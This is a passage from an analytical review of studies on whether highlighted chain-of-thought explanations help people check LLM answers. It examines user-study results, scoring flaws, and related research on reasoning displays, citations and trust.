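Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 undergraduate and graduate students and asked each to judge whether ten answers were correct. The answers came from a pool of 120 HoT responses, half right and half wrong, to arithmetic problems and questions about reading passages. Some students saw only highlighted responses, and the others saw only responses with the tags removed. Because the wording was otherwise the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the highlights better than the accuracy benchmarks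 do. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.21% | 54.83% |

Highlights cut checking time by about 24%, but they made readers more willing to accept an answer. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, readers would accept about 65% of the highlighted ones and 53% of the plain ones. Readers with highlights did little better than chance at judging wrong answers.

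The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Students' scores had standard deviations of 20 to 30 points. If the two groups were about the same size, the loss of 17.4 points on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors. The gain of 5.7 points on right answers is only about 0.9 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

### How often the model has to be right

If half of a model's answers are wrong, as in the study, highlights lower readers' overall accuracy from about 75.5% to 69.7%. Nguyen and colleagues consider this average misleading because models are usually right more often than that. They estimate readers' overall accuracy *P* with the formula

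*P* = *m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × *w*

where *m* is the share of the model's answers that are right, and *r* and *w* are readers' accuracy on right and wrong answers. Highlights make no difference to *P* when

84.48*m* + 54.83(1 − *m*) = 78.82*m* + 72.21(1 − *m*)

This simplifies to 5.66*m* = 17.38(1 − *m*), so *m* is about 0.754. By this formula, highlights help readers overall only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the small gain on right answers.

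Nguyen and colleagues applied the formula to 17 tasks and five models, and estimated an average gain of 3.33 points. Most of those models were right at least 80% of the time on most of the tasks, so the formula predicts a gain. But the estimate also counts improvements in the models' own answers with HoT. On the algebra problems in AQUA, Gemini-1.5-Flash was right 81% of the time with ordinary chain of thought and 96% with HoT. Readers' estimated accuracy rises from 77.6% to 83.3%, but it would reach only 79.0% if the model had still been right 81% of the time. Across all the tasks, about 2.7 of the 3.33 points come from the highlights and the rest from better answers.

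The estimate also assumes that readers would do as well on the other tasks as they did on the two kinds of question in the study. Even on that assumption, highlights don't help on every task. On SpartQA, where the models were right 59% to 72% of the time with HoT, the estimate falls for all five models, by 2.17 points on average.

The 17 tasks leave out the altered puzzles and maths problems, on which HoT improved the models' accuracy most. Even with HoT, the models got only about 49% of these right, up from 40%. When the formula is applied to them, readers' accuracy falls from 74.8% to 69.2%. People may also choose to check answers they have reason to doubt, which are probably right less often than the model's answers in general.

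Overall accuracy treats rejecting a right answer as no worse than accepting a wrong one. Someone who intends to act on the answer may care more about the second mistake. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures it with "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Applying that definition to the HoT results gives:

| Model's answers that are right | Readers' accuracy, plain | Readers' accuracy, highlighted | False trust, plain | False trust, highlighted |
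|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 5.6% |

With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights improve readers' overall accuracy, but a larger share of the answers they accept are wrong than without highlights. The same is true at any other model accuracy, as long as the highlights don't change how often the model is right.

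### Answers that ran out of time

The study has a flaw that could exaggerate the harm from highlighting. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the judgment as "incorrect", reasoning that someone who can't verify an answer in two minutes probably has little confidence in it. Running out of time therefore earned credit when the answer was wrong, even if the student hadn't found the error, and counted as a mistake when the answer was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That would raise their score on wrong answers and lower it on right ones, which matches the results.

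Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many judgments timed out, but the scores on right answers suggest a limit on how much timeouts could explain. If the two groups were equally good at judging answers and differed only in that the group without highlights timed out on an extra 6.7% of them, that would explain the whole gap on right answers. But it would raise the score on wrong answers only from 54.8% to 57.9%, leaving more than 14 points of the 17.4-point gap unexplained.

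Students might have timed out more often on wrong answers because they kept looking for an error that they sensed but couldn't find. But timeouts could explain the whole gap only if the group without highlights had timed out on about 38% more of the wrong answers than the group with highlights. So most of the harm is probably real, while the gain on right answers may come from the scoring rule. Results that leave out the timed-out judgments would settle the matter.

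### How highlights misled readers

Nguyen and colleagues give four examples of wrong answers that readers accepted. One is about an American football game. The passage states that Garrett Hartley kicked field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter, and later that he won the game with a 37-yard field goal. The question was how many field goals he kicked in that quarter. The model didn't highlight the 37-yard kick and answered two instead of three. A reader who looked only at the highlights would have found two field goals, matching the answer.

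In another example, the highlights were correct but the reasoning left out a step. Arash has ¥90 towards a music festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model had to work out how much more he needs. It calculated that the club would pay ¥84, but then subtracted only Arash's ¥90 from the total and answered ¥330 instead of ¥246. Every number from the question was present, but the highlights could not mark the missing subtraction because the model never wrote it.

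The other two mistakes were a misread question and a multiplication error. One question asked how many regions an uprising started in, and the model answered six instead of three because it also counted regions the uprising had spread to. In the last example, it gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097, which is hard to catch without scratch paper, even in highlighted text.

The football answer may well have been faithful, since the model seems to have overlooked the third field goal and its highlights left it out too. Readers would have had reason to search the rest of the passage for missed facts only if they took the highlights as a record of what the model used rather than a guide to everything relevant. More faithful tags would not necessarily have helped them catch the error, because that depends on how people interpret the highlights.

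A reader study could test faithfulness by asking people to use the highlights to predict how the model's answer would change if a phrase in the question changed. Running the model on the altered question would show whether their predictions were right.

### Warning readers about doubtful tags

As a possible remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing less reliable tags in fainter colours. They had another model, Gemini-3-Flash, rate its confidence in each tag as low, medium or high, based on whether the tagged phrase was important to the question and whether it matched the other phrases with the same number. They tried this on 240 HoT responses, half of them correct.

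The judge gave low confidence to 13.8% of the tags in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. But it gave high confidence to 73.0% of the tags in wrong answers, so most of them would still appear in full colour. Faint tags would also be a poor warning of a wrong answer if the model were usually right. If it were right 90% of the time, and right and wrong answers had the same number of tags on average, about 80% of the faint tags would be in right answers.

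The ratings also can't catch some of the mistakes that misled readers. The 37-yard field goal had no tag for the judge to rate, and the tags in the festival problem deserved high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues did not show readers the ratings, so it is unknown whether seeing them would reduce misplaced trust.

Another approach, introduced in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), is an interface called ReasonDiag that flags possible errors of fact or logic in the reasoning and shows readers which later steps depend on them. In a test on 13 long reasoning texts, it caught about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The 16 people who tried it rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, so the ratings don't show whether people found more errors than they would have in plain text.

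Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether highlights would help models check answers. Six models judged 500 responses, half of them right, with and without the tags. The results were mixed:

- The two OpenAI models and DeepSeek-R1 became slightly better at recognising right answers and worse at catching wrong ones, like the students.
- The two Gemini models changed in the opposite direction.
- Llama 3.2 90B caught 59.6% of the wrong answers with tags and 47.2% without, and did slightly better on right answers too.

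The improvement for Llama disappeared when it received the answers as screenshots with coloured highlights. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that highlights don't consistently help models check answers. Without tags, one of the OpenAI models recognised 95.2% of the right answers but caught only 43.2% of the wrong ones, so a model can tend to accept wrong answers even when nothing is highlighted.

### Other ways of displaying reasoning

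A later study found that an interface with coloured highlights helped readers catch errors. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 125 undergraduates on four ways of showing solutions to school maths problems. Anh Totti Nguyen worked on both this study and HoT. One interactive interface showed the question and solution side by side and used the same colour for a quantity in both. It also summarised the problem and showed one step at a time. The other two interactive interfaces presented the solution as lines of code or as a diagram.

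| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Coloured steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with plain text, but not significantly faster with any of them. Several differences in design could explain why colours were associated with better error detection here and worse in the HoT study. Students had no time limit, and they had to name the faulty step when they rejected a solution, which gave them a reason to read closely. The interface's other features may also have mattered more than the colours.

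Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have judged 90% correctly, more than the average in any group. Those scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the interfaces made people too suspicious of right answers. The scores for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because a student couldn't have found it just by rejecting every solution.

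Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet tag finished solutions, most of which contained deliberately inserted errors. Because the tags were added afterwards, the colours could not have shown how a model reached its answer, but the interface was still useful to readers.

More structure doesn't always help people check answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared reasoning that GPT-5 wrote in six formats, none of which used HoT's highlights. Some of the reasoning was correct, and some had an inserted error.

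| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several chains, with a score for their agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

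People liked the plan best, but they raised the fewest false alarms and located the most errors with ordinary chain of thought. Their preferences were therefore a poor guide to which format helped them check the reasoning. Each person judged only one problem per format in this part of the study, so ordinary chain of thought may have led to only about three fewer false alarms than each of the two worst formats. The difference in errors located between chain of thought and the plan is larger and more convincing.

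This result doesn't contradict the study of interactive interfaces, because the two studies varied different things. Zhou and colleagues changed only how the solution looked. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, which also changed the wording and length of the reasoning. The extra false alarms are also the opposite of the HoT result, where highlights made people accept too many answers.

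### Citations and trust

Studies of citations suggest that a visible link to evidence can raise trust even if nobody follows it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. The links came either from a web search for pages relevant to the finished answer or from a random selection of the citations for other people's questions.

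People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. Five citations did not raise trust more than one. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77%). Those who checked reported less trust, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The search for citations began only after each answer was complete, so the extra trust was not evidence of faithfulness.

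HoT's highlights are easier to check because they refer to a question on the same page. That may make people more likely to follow them back to the question, but doing so confirms only that the highlighted phrase appears there, as the phrases in the festival problem did.

Ding and colleagues measured trust without testing whether it was deserved. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared people's reliance with the accuracy of the answers. Sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. A source can supply information that the model got wrong or left out, whereas a HoT highlight points back to a question the reader already has. This may be why sources helped people catch wrong answers and highlights did not.

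People's stated trust may also differ from their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that answers questions about research papers and links each claim to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but did not rely on it significantly less. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust didn't always match the quality of the answer, and that some ignored the explanations when they felt they knew the topic. A warning beside HoT's highlights could likewise make people say they are more cautious without helping them reject more wrong answers, so a test of the fainter tags would need to measure people's judgments of the answers as well as their stated trust.
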